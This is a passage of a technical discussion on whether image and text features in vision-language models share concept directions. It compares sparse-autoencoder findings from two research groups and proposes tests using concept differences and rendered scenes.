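Each method did best on planted data that met its assumption. Lee and colleagues' results at 0° support Dhimoïla and colleagues' choice of a shared autoencoder for that case. In both datasets, a shared concept has the same strength in an image and its caption, so neither dataset tests concepts like the sky, which photographs often show but captions rarely mention.

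Lee and colleagues prove that a modality gap requires some concept whose image and text directions differ. An image-only concept meets this condition because its text direction is zero. The proof therefore doesn't rule out Dhimoïla and colleagues' proposal that the gap comes entirely from concepts that belong to one modality.

An angle between the image and text features isn't decisive either. Any two directions less than 90° apart can be described as a common direction halfway between them plus a part specific to each modality. At 60°, the common part has a weight of 0.87 and the specific part 0.5. In the dog example, the split features have a cosine distance of 0.36, but the same data also fit a dictionary with a single dog feature.

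The accounts differ on whether the specific parts recur across concepts. If dogs, cars and beaches all have the same image-specific part, a shared dictionary is simpler because one extra feature covers them all. It is simpler to use two directions per concept if each concept has its own image-specific part. Researchers could test this by subtracting the text direction from the image direction for many matched concepts and checking whether the differences lie along a few common directions.

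The existing results suggest both an offset that most concepts share and differences specific to individual concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues' strong, nearly parallel features look like the shared offset. Lee and colleagues found large distances even though their separate autoencoders each have a bias term, which can absorb a constant offset. The remaining difference may be specific to individual concepts or may be estimation error.

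*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* provides evidence that doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder. It took the vector for a word in Gemma 3 4B and adjusted a grey image until the image's vector pointed in a similar direction. For vectors from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised the intended concept in more than half of the animal images and 70% of the season images when given the category. A text direction can be enough to produce a recognisable picture, so the two modalities must have something in common. But the result doesn't show that their directions are identical, since the image only has to come closer to the text direction than other images do.

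Rendered scenes would allow a more direct test. Researchers could change an object from red to blue in both the scene and its caption, run both versions through CLIP, and compare the change in the image embedding with the change in the text embedding. Any constant offset cancels out in these differences. Repeating the test with different scenes would show how much the image-based estimates of the same colour change vary. If the image and text estimates differ by no more than that, image and text probably share one direction for the colour change. A consistently larger angle between them would support Lee and colleagues' account.
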